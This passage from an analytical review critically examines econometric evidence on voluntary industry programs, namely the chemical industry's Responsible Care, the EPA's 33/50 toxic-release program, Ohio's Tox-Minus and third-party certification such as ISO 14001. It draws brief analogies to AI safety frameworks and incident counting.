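The link between the instrument and joining is also less certain than the coefficient suggests. Li and colleagues expected the opposite relationship, because a firm already paying for costly controls might not want to pay for a voluntary program too. In their data for 1995 to 2010, firms with a higher share were, if anything, less likely to be members (−0.33, standard error 0.22). An instrument can work in one period and fail in another, but it is a bad sign that a relationship in either direction is easy to explain.

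### Why the two estimates differ

The published study also used matching, which produced an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The two estimates differ because the methods treat unmeasured hazards differently.

An accident either happens or does not, so for the main estimate Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a pair of equations for yes-or-no outcomes, called a bivariate probit:

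plant *i* is a member in year *t* if α₁Zᵢₜ + α₂Xᵢₜ > εᵢₜ

plant *i* has an accident in year *t* if β₁Rᵢₜ + β₂Xᵢₜ > νᵢₜ

Z is the instrument, X stands for the measured traits, and R equals 1 for members and 0 for others. The terms ε and ν stand for everything unmeasured, and the model estimates the correlation between them, ρ. A positive ρ means that unmeasured factors that make a firm more likely to join also make accidents more likely. The estimate for all accidents was 0.29, which means that members were more accident-prone than their measured traits suggest. The model implies that they would have had more accidents without the program.

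Matching in effect assumes that ρ is zero. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, and the matching estimate is that the program reduced their rate by 0.66. This implies a rate of about 2.25 without the program, and so a reduction of about 29%. The estimate that uses the instrument implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the program, almost four times the rate at non-member plants.

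Members plausibly had hidden hazards, since they were dirtier than similar firms when the program began. But the estimate of ρ depends on the instrument and on the assumption that the unmeasured factors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Matching requires neither the instrument nor that assumption, but if the firms that joined were more safety-minded than others, even its estimate of 0.66 is too high.

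The larger estimate is also imprecise and is significant only at the 10% level. The estimated average reduction across all plants, both members and non-members, is 1.8 accidents per 100 plants, with a standard error of 1.1. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 4 to an increase of about 0.4, so the data are consistent with a benefit as small as the matching estimate, or with none. If there was a benefit, the matching estimate is the better guide to its size.

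Finger and Gamper-Rabindran valued the avoided accidents by multiplying the estimated yearly reduction in accidents per plant by the 1,037 member plants and by $26 million, a figure for property damage per accident from other studies. The matching estimate gives 0.0066 × 1,037 × $26 million, or about $180 million a year, and the instrumental-variable estimate gives about $800 million.

Both figures may be too high. The 1,037 plants include every plant that was ever a member. The data contain 7,929 plant-years of membership, or about 660 plants a year if spread over the twelve years from 1990. Using 660 plants lowers the $180 million to about $113 million. An average of $26 million also seems high for a set of accidents that includes falls, although it leaves out the cost of deaths and injuries.

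### More code-related accidents than accidents

The estimates for the different kinds of accident do not fit together. All rates in the table are accidents per 100 member plants a year:

| Accidents | Number in the data | Actual rate | Estimated rate with the program | Estimated rate without it | Reduction | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 304 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 4.31 | 2.99 | 0.29 |
| Code-related | 212 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 6.70 | 5.75 | 0.52 |
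| Fatal | 110 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.60 (not significant) | 0.15 |

The reduction in code-related accidents is almost twice the reduction in all accidents, which could in principle happen if other accidents became more common. But the table also implies that without the program, members would have had 6.70 code-related accidents per 100 plants and only 4.31 accidents in total. That is impossible because the total includes code-related accidents.

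The impossible figures can arise because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated a separate model for each kind of accident, and the method does not require the estimates to be consistent across models. The estimated benefit in each model depends on the estimate of members' hidden danger. The estimated reduction in accidents is largest where ρ is highest and smallest where ρ is lowest.

A rough calculation shows how imprecise the estimates are. If all member plants were alike and their accident rate with the program were known exactly, the 95% interval for the program's coefficient would correspond to a rate without the program of 1.3 to 13 accidents per 100 plants, or 0.7 to 34 for code-related accidents. The reported 85.9% reduction in code-related accidents is therefore not credible as a measurement, and the 69.3% figure comes from the same kind of model. Better estimates would have helped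 test whether the codes themselves prevented accidents, because code-related accidents should then have fallen more steeply than the others.

Much of this imprecision comes from how rare accidents are. A pollution study has a measurement for each plant-year, but in the accident study almost 99% of plant-years contain no accident, and the evidence about members comes from about 126 events.

If members and other plants had differed only in membership, that number would have been enough to detect a reduction of about a third of an accident per 100 plants, since the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.16 per 100 plants. With the instrument, the standard error rises to 1.1. Anyone counting serious AI incidents would face the same difficulty.

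Even a precise result would be weak evidence about whether the program prevents disasters, because nothing on the scale of Bhopal happened at these plants between 1988 and 2001. A program that prevents falls and small fires may also do little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Later data do not show the same benefit

Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no reduction in accidents. The program's coefficient was 0.12 (standard error 0.24), compared with −0.54 (0.29) in the earlier study. The comparison is less direct because their period includes several years after outside audits became compulsory in 2005. The appendix to a later version, *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), gives a separate estimate for 1995 to 2004, before the audits. That coefficient was 0.49 (0.31), which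 points toward more accidents among members but is not statistically significant.

The 2014 version suggests that the program may have worked only in its early years and for its early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up on safety. The second explanation would be good news, since it could mean that members' methods had spread to other companies. But the earlier result may have been fragile, given its wide interval.

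The later data are too weak to distinguish between these explanations. The 2014 sample contains only 150 accidents, 55 of them at member plants, and it leaves out plants that entered or left the program because they changed owners. The instrument also predicted membership poorly.

### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care reduced accidents because safety was in members' own interest. A firm can expect to pay less for liability and insurance if it prevents an accident, but it may gain nothing by cutting its toxic releases, because several of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated and most of the harm falls on other people.

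They also think improving safety costs less than cutting pollution. Safety depends heavily on senior managers' attention, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate, whereas cutting pollution takes capital to redesign a process or treat the waste. Responsible Care was well suited to getting managers' attention. In addition to the signed self-assessments, it required plants to audit their own safety, and at quarterly regional meetings the heads of leading firms put pressure on the heads of lagging ones.

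The accident data can't confirm this account because they include no measure of managers' attention, insurance premiums or the cost of safety improvements.

Some outside evidence supports the claim about attention. *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, a study of 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985, found that a 10% increase in inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. The timing and pattern of firms' responses suggested that they were not simply weighing the expected fine against the cost of compliance. Unlike those inspections, however, Responsible Care carried no penalties.

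Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an example of poor management, but it only partly supports their argument. Investigators blamed cost-cutting and a failure to invest as well as weak oversight, so safety can also require capital.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured the harm that one company's accident does to other companies. That harm would explain why executives pressed their peers on safety. They did not test whether routine releases cause similar harm. Members could share ways of cutting pollution through the program as well as safety know-how, so sharing alone does not explain the contrast between safety and pollution.

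Government regulation may have contributed to the difference in accidents between members and non-members. In 1992 OSHA introduced Process Safety Management, a standard for preventing chemical accidents. It applied to both groups, but if members ran more of the hazardous processes, it would have prevented more accidents at their plants. An analysis that did not fully account for those hazards would attribute the extra reduction to Responsible Care.

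Measurement could also explain part of the contrast. More careful reporting may have inflated members' reported toxic releases, while deaths are hard to miss or undercount. Yet the estimated reduction in fatal accidents, which should be the most reliably recorded, was not statistically significant. The two studies also used different instruments and models, which may account for some of the gap between their results. A fairer test would apply one method to both outcomes at the same plants.

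## The EPA's 33/50 program

The EPA launched 33/50 in early 1991, while the chemical industry was still introducing Responsible Care. It was for companies that released any of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, chloroform, cyanides, lead, mercury and several common solvents. The agency picked these from the roughly 320 chemicals then on the Toxics Release Inventory because they were highly toxic and released in large amounts, and because companies seemed able to use less of them. About 70% of the releases went into the air.

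The program was named for its goals of cutting national releases of these chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Releases here include waste that a plant sends elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The EPA set no targets for individual companies. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that more than 82% of participants set their own. Nobody could enforce these targets, and a company faced no penalty for refusing to join, missing its target or dropping out.

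In March 1991, the EPA sent letters inviting the 509 companies with the largest releases to join, and in July it wrote to 4,534 others. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 had joined. *Impact of EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a preliminary draft by Bi and Khanna (2008), reports that 64% of the March group joined, compared with 15% of the July group. Participants accounted for about 60% of all releases of the 17 chemicals.

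In return, the EPA offered workshops, technical information and public recognition. It named participants in its yearly reports and gave them a certificate for joining. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) describes another certificate for companies that eliminated their releases of the chemicals or cut them by more than 100 million pounds. The publicity may not have been worth much. Innes and Sam found little sign that it reached the broader public, and even researchers had to make an effort to get participants' names.

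The EPA declared that releases had fallen by half in 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

### Why the headline proves little

The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the program existed. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, writing in the magazine Resources in 1994, calculated that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16% between 1988 and 1990. In Bi and Khanna's data, the decline reached 29.5% by 1991 and 57.6% by 1995. So more than a quarter of the total decline came before the program began, or about half if the 1991 decline is counted too. Much of the 1991 decline probably should be counted, because most companies got their letter in July or later and factories need time to change their processes.

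Companies already had a reason to cut their toxic releases. When the inventory's first data came out, Monsanto discovered that it was one of the country's largest polluters, and its chief executive pledged to reduce its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992. Citizen groups then took out a full-page ad in the New York Times listing the ten worst corporate polluters of land, water and air. Companies on the list immediately approached the EPA with promises to improve.

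The early baseline also let firms join to get credit for earlier cuts, a problem Harrison described, but there is little sign that many did. In Innes and Sam's sample, future participants cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for other companies.

Other rules covered the same chemicals. Two of the 17, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required industry to phase them out by 1996. They made up about 14% of releases in 1988. During the program, their releases fell by 86% and releases of the other 15 fell by 40%, so the two chemicals account for about a quarter of the overall reduction.

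All 17 chemicals were also on the list of hazardous air pollutants in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Companies knew the EPA would write technology standards for these pollutants within the decade, so cutting emissions early could save them money later. The separate Early Reductions Program gave companies more time to comply with those standards if they made enforceable cuts in advance. Arora and Cason note that a company could count the same cut toward both programs.

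The better evidence for 33/50 is a comparison with chemicals it did not target. Arora and Cason found that between 1988 and 1990, releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell more slowly than releases of the other chemicals in the inventory (16% against 24%). From 1990 to 1991, they fell much faster (21% against 8%). The ozone treaty explains at most part of this gap, because releases of the 15 program chemicals it did not cover fell by more than 45% between 1990 and 1996, while releases of chemicals outside the program fell by 25%.

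This comparison removes the effect of anything that reduced all toxic releases equally, such as lower production, but not the effect of the coming air rules, which applied to all of the program's chemicals and only some of the others. From 1990 to 1996, participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59%, and companies outside the program cut theirs by 43%. The outside companies' cuts could be a spillover from the program, since Arora and Cason point out that substitutes for the chemicals became easier to buy. They could equally mean that most of the decline had nothing to do with the program.

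### Studies that compared companies

Studies by the economist Madhu Khanna and several co-authors find that 33/50 reduced pollution, but studies by another economist, Neha Khanna, with Martina Vidovic find that it did not.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied companies in the chemical industry. They modeled which companies joined, then used the result to correct for selection bias when estimating the program's effect on releases. Participation led to a statistically significant decline in releases between 1991 and 1993, which Innes and Sam put at less than 19%. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. If so, the cuts cost participants money in the short term, which counts against the view that they only took credit for cuts they had already made.

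In a 2006 study, Gamper-Rabindran compared each plant's releases of 15 of the program's 17 chemicals before and after the program, leaving out the two that deplete ozone. According to Bi and Khanna's summary, the effect varied by industry and by whether the waste went into air, water or land. Griffiths and colleagues add that in most industries, participants did no better than nonparticipants. Gamper-Rabindran also suggested that companies may have cut their reported releases by recycling more, although the program was meant to prevent waste from being produced.

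Vidovic and Khanna's 2007 study covered 1991 to 1995 and a wider range of industries than Khanna and Damon's. They found that the reduction disappeared once they accounted for the cuts companies had made before the program and for year effects, which capture whatever changed for all companies in a given year.

Year effects matter because membership grew while pollution was generally falling. Suppose every company's releases fall by 10% a year and joining changes nothing. No company is a member in 1990 and many are by 1993, so membership coincides with lower releases. An analysis without year effects would then attribute part of the general decline to the program. Innes and Sam note that Khanna and Damon omitted year effects.

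Innes and Sam included year effects and still found a large reduction. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, using fixed effects and a correction for selection bias. They estimated that joining cut a company's toxicity-weighted releases by over 45% of the 1990 level, and that most of the cut came in 1992, the first full year.

That figure is probably too high, because it comes from comparing companies in pounds rather than percentages. In 1990 the average participant released 0.90 million weighted pounds and the average non-participant 0.12 million. If both groups had halved their releases, participants would have cut 0.45 million pounds and the others 0.06 million. In a comparison in pounds, the difference would look like an effect of the program equal to 44% of what participants released in 1990. Innes and Sam's comparison is less crude than this one because they adjusted for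 the number of employees and factories, among other things, but neither fixed effects nor year effects solves the problem.

In their data, participants cut their releases by 50% on average between 1991 and 1995, and non-participants by 34%. The gap of about 16 points, uncorrected for selection bias, is close to Khanna and Damon's estimate.

The correction for selection bias is also open to some doubt, because it relies partly on the assumption that a company's cuts between 1988 and 1990 affected whether it joined but did not otherwise affect its later pollution. Khanna and Damon made the same assumption, as did Gamper-Rabindran. Bi and Khanna tested it on plant data and rejected it. Their result is plausible, since a company that has just made its cheapest cuts has fewer cheap ones left.

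In *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?*, Sam, Innes and Khanna examined whether the program worked by changing how companies managed pollution. According to Bi and Khanna, participants were more likely to adopt total quality environmental management, which applies quality-control methods to waste. Adopting it reduced releases, and joining 33/50 reduced them further. This is one way a program without penalties could have an effect. But a company with ambitious environmental managers might well join the program and adopt these methods without the first causing the second.

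### Two studies of individual plants

All these studies treated a company as a participant if any part of it joined, and Gamper-Rabindran assumed that all of its plants took part. But Bi and Khanna used records from the firm Hampshire Research and found that only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by joining companies had made their own commitment to the EPA.

They analyzed 12,463 plants, comparing those that had committed with all the others. In simplified form, their model is

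Δyᵢₜ = ρΔyᵢₜ₋₁ + γPᵢₜ + bₜ + controls + error

Here y is the logarithm of a plant's releases and Δy is the change in y since the previous year. P equals 1 from the year the plant joined, and bₜ is the year effect. The model includes the previous year's change because plants adjust gradually. Bi and Khanna's instruments were each plant's releases in 1988 and 1989 and whether its owner was invited in 1991.

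The estimate of γ was −0.35 (standard error 0.085). Because *e* to the power −0.35 is 0.70, a participating plant's releases ended each year about 30% lower than they otherwise would have. The effect was almost the same for the two ozone-depleting chemicals (−0.29) as for the other 15 (−0.30), so the Montreal Protocol does not explain it. The final version, Bi and Khanna (2012), *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

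The draft's estimate is too large to take literally. A cut of 30% a year compounds to 83% after five years, on top of the general decline in releases. Participating plants released an average of 109,000 pounds in 1990. A 30% annual cut from the program alone would have reduced their average for 1991 to 1995 to about 43,000 pounds, but the actual average was about 85,000. A few very large plants can dominate an average in pounds, so the two figures need not match exactly, but the gap is wide. Alternative models in the draft's appendix suggest a reduction of 20 to 22%, which is more plausible.

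Vidovic and Khanna used the same records of commitments but looked only at 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined, comparing the plants that had committed with those that had not. They reasoned that a company could get the EPA's recognition by enrolling a single plant and that its other plants shared the benefit, so a plant gained nothing extra by committing. In this sample, committed plants did not cut their releases significantly more than the rest.

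The choice of comparison group can produce this disagreement. Suppose committed plants cut their releases by 50%, uncommitted plants of the same companies by 48%, and plants of companies that never joined by 35%. Vidovic and Khanna would find an effect of 2 percentage points. Bi and Khanna, who compared committed plants with the other two groups combined, would find an effect somewhere between 2 and 15 points.

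Which answer is better depends on why the joining companies cut releases so much at plants they hadn't committed to the program. Head office may have joined the program and then told every plant to cut back. If so, the program caused those cuts too, and Vidovic and Khanna's comparison leaves them out. But these companies may have been under more pressure from regulators or neighbors and would have cut their releases anyway. In that case, Bi and Khanna's comparison wrongly attributes the effect of that pressure to the program.

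Bi and Khanna's results suggest that neither explanation explains much. When they counted every plant of a joining company as a participant, as earlier studies had done, the estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.057. About 18% of those plants had committed, and 18% of −0.35 is −0.063, so the smaller estimate is about what you would expect if uncommitted plants improved no faster than plants elsewhere. But in that case, Vidovic and Khanna should also have found a large effect.

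Vidovic and Khanna examined the disagreement in a supplement, *Sensitivity Analysis* (2011). They applied Bi and Khanna's method to a similarly wide set of plants, including those of companies that never joined. A 2009 version of Bi and Khanna's study had produced estimates of −0.17 and −0.24. Vidovic and Khanna got +0.37 and +0.15, which point toward higher releases, though neither is significant at the 5% level. The comparison group therefore cannot explain all of the disagreement, and some of it probably comes from how each team assembled its data.

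The supplement also shows that Vidovic and Khanna's own result depends on the choice of model. They had to predict which plants would join before estimating the effect of joining. When they predicted this with a simpler model, which drops a plant from the data once it has joined, they found a large and significant reduction in releases. In other versions, the estimates ranged from −0.10 to −0.38 with standard errors of about 0.45, so the data are consistent with a large reduction, no effect or a large increase.

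Their models also adjust for each plant's total toxic releases, which include releases of the 17 chemicals. If committing to the program reduced those releases, it would have reduced the total too, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect. Vidovic and Khanna give good reason to doubt the size of Bi and Khanna's estimate, but they do not show that the program failed.

### Early and late joiners

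Bi and Khanna also estimated separate effects for plants that joined in 1991 and plants that joined later. Only the early joiners cut their releases faster than other plants. The estimated effect was −0.88 for early joiners, with a standard error of 0.33, and +0.18 for late joiners, which was not significant.

Again, the direction is more believable than the size, since −0.88 would mean that early joiners eliminated almost 99% of their releases within five years. Bi and Khanna suggest that late joiners were free riding on the good reputation the program had by then. But many early joiners belonged to the largest polluters, which had the most to cut and the most bad publicity to live down. According to Arora and Cason, the EPA also consulted these companies extensively and had comparatively little contact with those it invited later. The difference may therefore be due to the agency's attention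 rather than to when a plant joined.

### After the program ended

The EPA closed the program in 1995, and companies that had cut releases only to earn recognition might then have let them rise again. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) followed about 20,000 plants until 2013, using difference-in-differences with plant fixed effects and a 1988–1990 baseline. It found that participation lowered toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by 25% during the program, 33% from 1996 to 2004, and 28% from 2005 to 2013.

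They then used an instrumental variable: whether a plant's owner was among the first companies the EPA invited. The estimated reduction rose to 66% during the program and more than 90% afterward. This is a poor instrument. Hoang and colleagues say the EPA chose these companies because Fortune magazine ranked them among the top companies, not because of their emissions. Vidovic and Khanna, citing the EPA's own report, say these companies had the highest releases of the 17 chemicals. The biggest polluters had the most to cut and the most reason to expect scrutiny, whether or not they joined the program.

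The estimates of 25 to 33% avoid that problem but depend on the assumption of parallel trends, which Hoang and colleagues could check for only the three years before the program. Their results for other chemicals give reason to doubt that assumption. Participants also released less of the chemicals that 33/50 did not target, by 10% during the program, 26% in the next period and 58% in the last. Hoang and colleagues regard this as a side benefit of the program, because a company that learns to prevent one kind of waste can apply the lesson to others. But it would be odd for a program that ended in 1995 to have its largest effect after 2005, on chemicals it never covered. A simpler explanation is that releases from participating plants followed a different trend for other reasons, which would also cast doubt on the results for the 17 targeted chemicals.

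Evidence on innovation makes a growing effect harder to explain. Plants report to the inventory the steps they take to prevent waste, such as changing raw materials or stopping leaks. Hoang and colleagues found that participants reported more such steps than other plants during the program, but the difference shrank later. They also cite a study by Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that participants filed more environmental patents while the program ran and fewer after it closed.

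### Whether regulators went easier on members

The EPA told companies that joining would not affect how it enforced the law. Arora and Cason found no sign of favoritism in the fines the EPA imposed in 1993 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Of the 23 companies fined, eight were participants, and they paid the highest fines. But this is a small number of cases under one law, and participants were mostly large companies, which may receive larger fines.

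Innes and Sam had much more data, covering Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. They found that companies with a recent enforcement action were 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, the plants of companies that had joined received 26% or 37% fewer inspections than otherwise expected, depending on the model, and were 44% less likely to face an enforcement action. These estimates account for each plant's earlier releases, so they do not simply reflect regulators paying less attention to cleaner plants.

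The raw inspection figures are less dramatic. The share of participants' plants that regulators inspected each year fell from 32% before the program to 30% during it, while the share for other companies' plants rose from 25% to 28%. Some of this convergence could have happened without favoritism, since regulators who have inspected one group heavily may turn to the other. The change in enforcement is harder to explain this way, because the two groups faced similar yearly rates of enforcement action before the program, 5% for participants' plants and 6% for others. During the program, the rates rose to 7.5% and 10.6%.

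If members did get lighter treatment, the program offered a reward that the EPA never advertised. Innes and Sam consider this a reasonable bargain, in which companies cut pollution and regulators save on inspections. But 33/50 would then not be a clean test of how companies act when recognition is their only reward. The bargain also carries a risk, because any company that joined without changing its practices would still have faced less scrutiny.

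### Ohio's Tox-Minus Initiative

Ohio's program took a similar approach with individual plants. The state regularly ranked among the most polluted in the inventory and wanted to change that. It offered technical help and publicity to plants that set their own reduction goals. All 53 participants reported their progress in the first year, but only 42 did so in the second.

Griffiths and colleagues, economists at the EPA, had usable data for 48 participants and 264 other plants, and estimated separate effects for being invited and for joining. In the matched sample, invited plants cut their yearly air emissions by about 708,000 pounds more than uninvited plants, and participants cut theirs by about 579,000 pounds more than non-participants.

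Neither effect was significant when Griffiths and colleagues used logarithms, which measure proportional change. They suggest that plants that declined the invitation took it as a warning to lower the total they reported and ignored percentages.

A simpler explanation is that Ohio invited its biggest emitters. Even in the matched sample, invited plants emitted about 1.2 million pounds a year more than similar uninvited plants before the program began. If every plant had then cut its emissions by 59%, the gap between the two groups would have shrunk by 708,000 pounds, which is the effect reported. Average emissions fell by roughly that percentage between 2003 and 2012: 69% among participants and 56% among their matches. The model compares whole periods rather than those two years, so the difference in initial emissions may not explain the entire result. Still, the evidence that the letters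 changed behavior is weaker than the result in pounds suggests.

The best evidence for Tox-Minus concerns chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act. Participants cut these by more than non-participants did, whether measured in pounds or in logarithms, although the result in logarithms was significant only at the 10% level. Plants may have joined to show regulators that they were reducing the pollution regulators watched most closely.

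Bi and Khanna, and Hoang and colleagues, both used the EPA's invitations as an instrument for joining 33/50. If letters from a regulator did work as a warning, they would have credited joining with cuts that the letters caused.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Sample | Comparison group | Treatment of time trends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies, 1991–1993 | Companies that did not join | No year effects | Reduction of less than 19% |
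| Gamper-Rabindran (2006) | Plants in several industries, 15 of the 17 chemicals | Plants of companies that did not join | One before-and-after change per plant | Mixed, with no reduction in most industries |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Companies in several industries, 1991–1995 | Companies that did not join | Year effects and earlier reductions | No significant effect |
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturers, 1989–1995 | Companies that did not join | Year effects, with releases in pounds | Reduction of over 45% |
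| Bi and Khanna (2008 draft) | 12,463 plants, 1991–1995 | All plants that had not committed | Year effects, with yearly changes in logarithms | Reduction of about 30% a year, from early joiners only |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2011) | 2,034 plants of 197 joining companies, 1991–1995 | Uncommitted plants of joining companies | Year effects and the previous year's releases | No significant effect |
| Hoang and colleagues | About 20,000 plants, 1988–2013 | Plants that did not take part | Difference-in-differences over three periods | Reduction of 25 to 33% |
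| Griffiths and colleagues (Ohio) | 48 participants and 48 matched plants, 2003–2012 | Matched plants that did not join | Difference-in-differences with a common trend | Reduction among invited plants and participants, in pounds only |

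## Outside audits in Responsible Care and ISO 14001

The early Responsible Care program and 33/50 both relied on companies to monitor themselves. Many researchers blame this for the programs' disappointing results, and the usual advice is to require third-party certification. The Future of Life Institute has a similar complaint about some AI safety frameworks. The chemical industry eventually adopted third-party certification, so economists have been able to test whether it helps.

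### The 2002 reform

By 2002, Responsible Care required little beyond what the law did. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules then covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Companies had begun to distance themselves from the program.

Outsiders also had reason to distrust Responsible Care. Li and colleagues report that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, 25% of plants were willing and able to share the information.

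In June 2002, the American Chemistry Council made outside certification compulsory for all members. It also replaced the old codes with a management system, in which a company sets goals, acts on them, checks the results and makes corrections. Auditors from accredited firms visit a member's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had to complete their first audits between 2005 and the end of 2007 and must renew their certificates every three years.

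The auditors certify that a company has a management system and can demonstrate progress, but they do not hold the company to any particular level of emissions or accidents.

### Emissions after certification

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The result held across a variety of models, including some with instrumental variables.

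Their 2013 draft used a slightly larger sample of 935 plants, 409 of which belonged to members. It regresses a plant's toxic air emissions on plant fixed effects, year effects, controls and a variable that equals 1 for member plants from 2005 onward and 0 otherwise. The coefficient on that variable, δ, is a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of certification.

With emissions in logarithms, δ was 0.048 (standard error 0.092), meaning members' emissions were about 5% higher than expected. With emissions in pounds, δ was −27,585 pounds per plant (standard error 15,254), a reduction significant only at the 10% level.

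The estimate in pounds has the same weakness as Innes and Sam's estimate for 33/50. Before certification, the average member plant released about 190,000 pounds a year and the average non-member plant 98,000. Non-members then cut their average by 18%. If members had also cut theirs by 18%, their reduction would have been about 17,000 pounds larger than the non-members', and the model's estimate of the effect of certification would have included most of that difference.

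But members' average fell by more than that, from about 190,000 pounds to 120,000. An average in pounds depends mostly on the largest plants, whereas an average of logarithms gives every plant equal weight. Certification may therefore have changed a few very large plants without changing the typical one. Or those plants may have cut back for unrelated reasons.

The yearly estimates suggest that any benefit came late. Compared with other plants, members' emissions were about 10% higher than expected in 2005 and 12% lower in 2010, and the shift between those years was statistically significant. This could mean that audits take several years to work. But a deep recession began in 2008, and the model doesn't include production, so a sharper fall in output at member plants would produce the same pattern.

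Selection bias is less of a problem here than in the studies of the program's early years, because most members had joined long before anyone proposed audits and the model has plant fixed effects. Vidovic and colleagues also tried instruments similar to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's, such as the emissions of a company's other plants, but in the draft these were too weak to be useful. One estimate implied that certification had cut 2005 emissions by 7.1 million pounds per plant, although the plants released an average of only 162,000 pounds.

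Selection caused by companies leaving the program is harder to dismiss. The draft leaves out plants that moved in or out of the program and counts companies as members only if they obtained the certificate, so the member group excludes any company that quit to avoid an audit. If audits worked mainly by driving out careless companies, the draft's results would not show it.

The timing could also hide part of the effect. Members knew in 2002 that auditors were coming, and some may have made improvements over the next two years to prepare. The model treats those years as the period before certification, so such improvements would reduce the estimated benefit.

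### Accidents after certification

Li and colleagues used the same approach to study accidents. In the published version, which covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010, they found that certification had no significant average effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

The raw counts in their 2014 draft, which covers 1,460 plants, show no improvement either. Member plants had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification began and 23 in the six years after, so their average rose from 3.2 to 3.8 a year. Other plants averaged 5.9 a year before and 6.0 after.

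The draft reports a significant reduction in one year, 2009, when member plants had no accidents. They also had none in 2004, before the audits started. Accidents were so rare that an occasional year without any is not surprising.

One result in Li and colleagues' 2017 appendix is more favorable. They fitted Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's model separately to the years before and after certification. The coefficient for membership changed from 0.49 to −0.88 (standard error 0.51), which suggests that members had fewer accidents once audits had begun. But the model needs a good instrument, and they used the share of a firm's emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which had almost no relationship with membership in the later years (−0.08, standard error 0.42). The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, which makes the difference-in-differences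 result more trustworthy.

Li and colleagues, like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, think safety is in companies' own interest, and they suggest that members would therefore follow the safety rules without an auditor. If so, audits should help most where the program had been failing, as it had with pollution. In 2014, Li and colleagues could cite an early version of the emissions study to support this, but the published version found no such benefit from audits.

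### How much certification could have helped

The 95% intervals show how large a benefit is still consistent with the data. The emissions figures below come from Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft, and the other figures from Li and colleagues' 2017 appendix.

| Outcome | Plant-years | Estimated effect of certification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air emissions, from logarithms | 12,999 | +5% | −12% to +26% |
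| Air emissions, pounds per plant a year | 12,999 | −27,600 | −57,500 to +2,300 |
| Accidents per 100 plants a year | 20,281 | +0.09 | −0.46 to +0.64 |
| Injuries per 100 plants a year | 10,315 | −4.1 | −11.5 to +3.3 |

For the typical plant, the emissions data rule out a large benefit. Certification would have had to cut emissions by about 14% to undo the 15.9% increase that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger attributed to the early program, and a cut of that size is just outside the interval. The comparison is rough because their figure is weighted by toxicity, while the later study adds up pounds. A plant that replaced a very toxic chemical with the same amount of a milder one would show no improvement in the later study.

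The estimate in pounds is consistent with a larger benefit. A cut of 57,500 pounds would be about 30% of the average member plant's releases before certification. Total pounds matter more to the people who breathe the air than the typical plant's record does, so the study does not rule out a worthwhile reduction.

The accident data rule out much less. Member plants averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, and the interval includes both a reduction of more than half that rate and an increase of more than three quarters of it. It excludes a reduction of 0.66, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's matching estimate for the early program as a whole. Certification therefore probably didn't reduce accidents by as much as the early program had, but it could have prevented a good share of those that remained.

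Neither study supports the claim that outside audits turned a failing program into a successful one. The audits may still have had smaller benefits, especially at the largest plants and in reducing accidents.

### ISO 14001

Responsible Care modeled its certificate on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Members can choose a combined certificate that covers both. Companies in any industry can use ISO 14001, and certification began in earnest in 1996, so researchers have been able to study it in far more plants than Responsible Care.

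ISO 14001 requires a plant to adopt an environmental policy and objectives, train its staff, assign responsibilities, keep documents and audit itself. An outside auditor then certifies that it has done so. According to the Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000), such systems aim at "continual improvement" instead of fixed discharge limits. One certified plant may therefore pollute far more than another, or more than an uncertified plant.

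Some early studies found that certified companies had reduced their waste, but these studies relied on surveys. Vidovic and colleagues point out that one study surveyed only certified companies, and that in others the people who judged the results had probably helped decide to seek certification.

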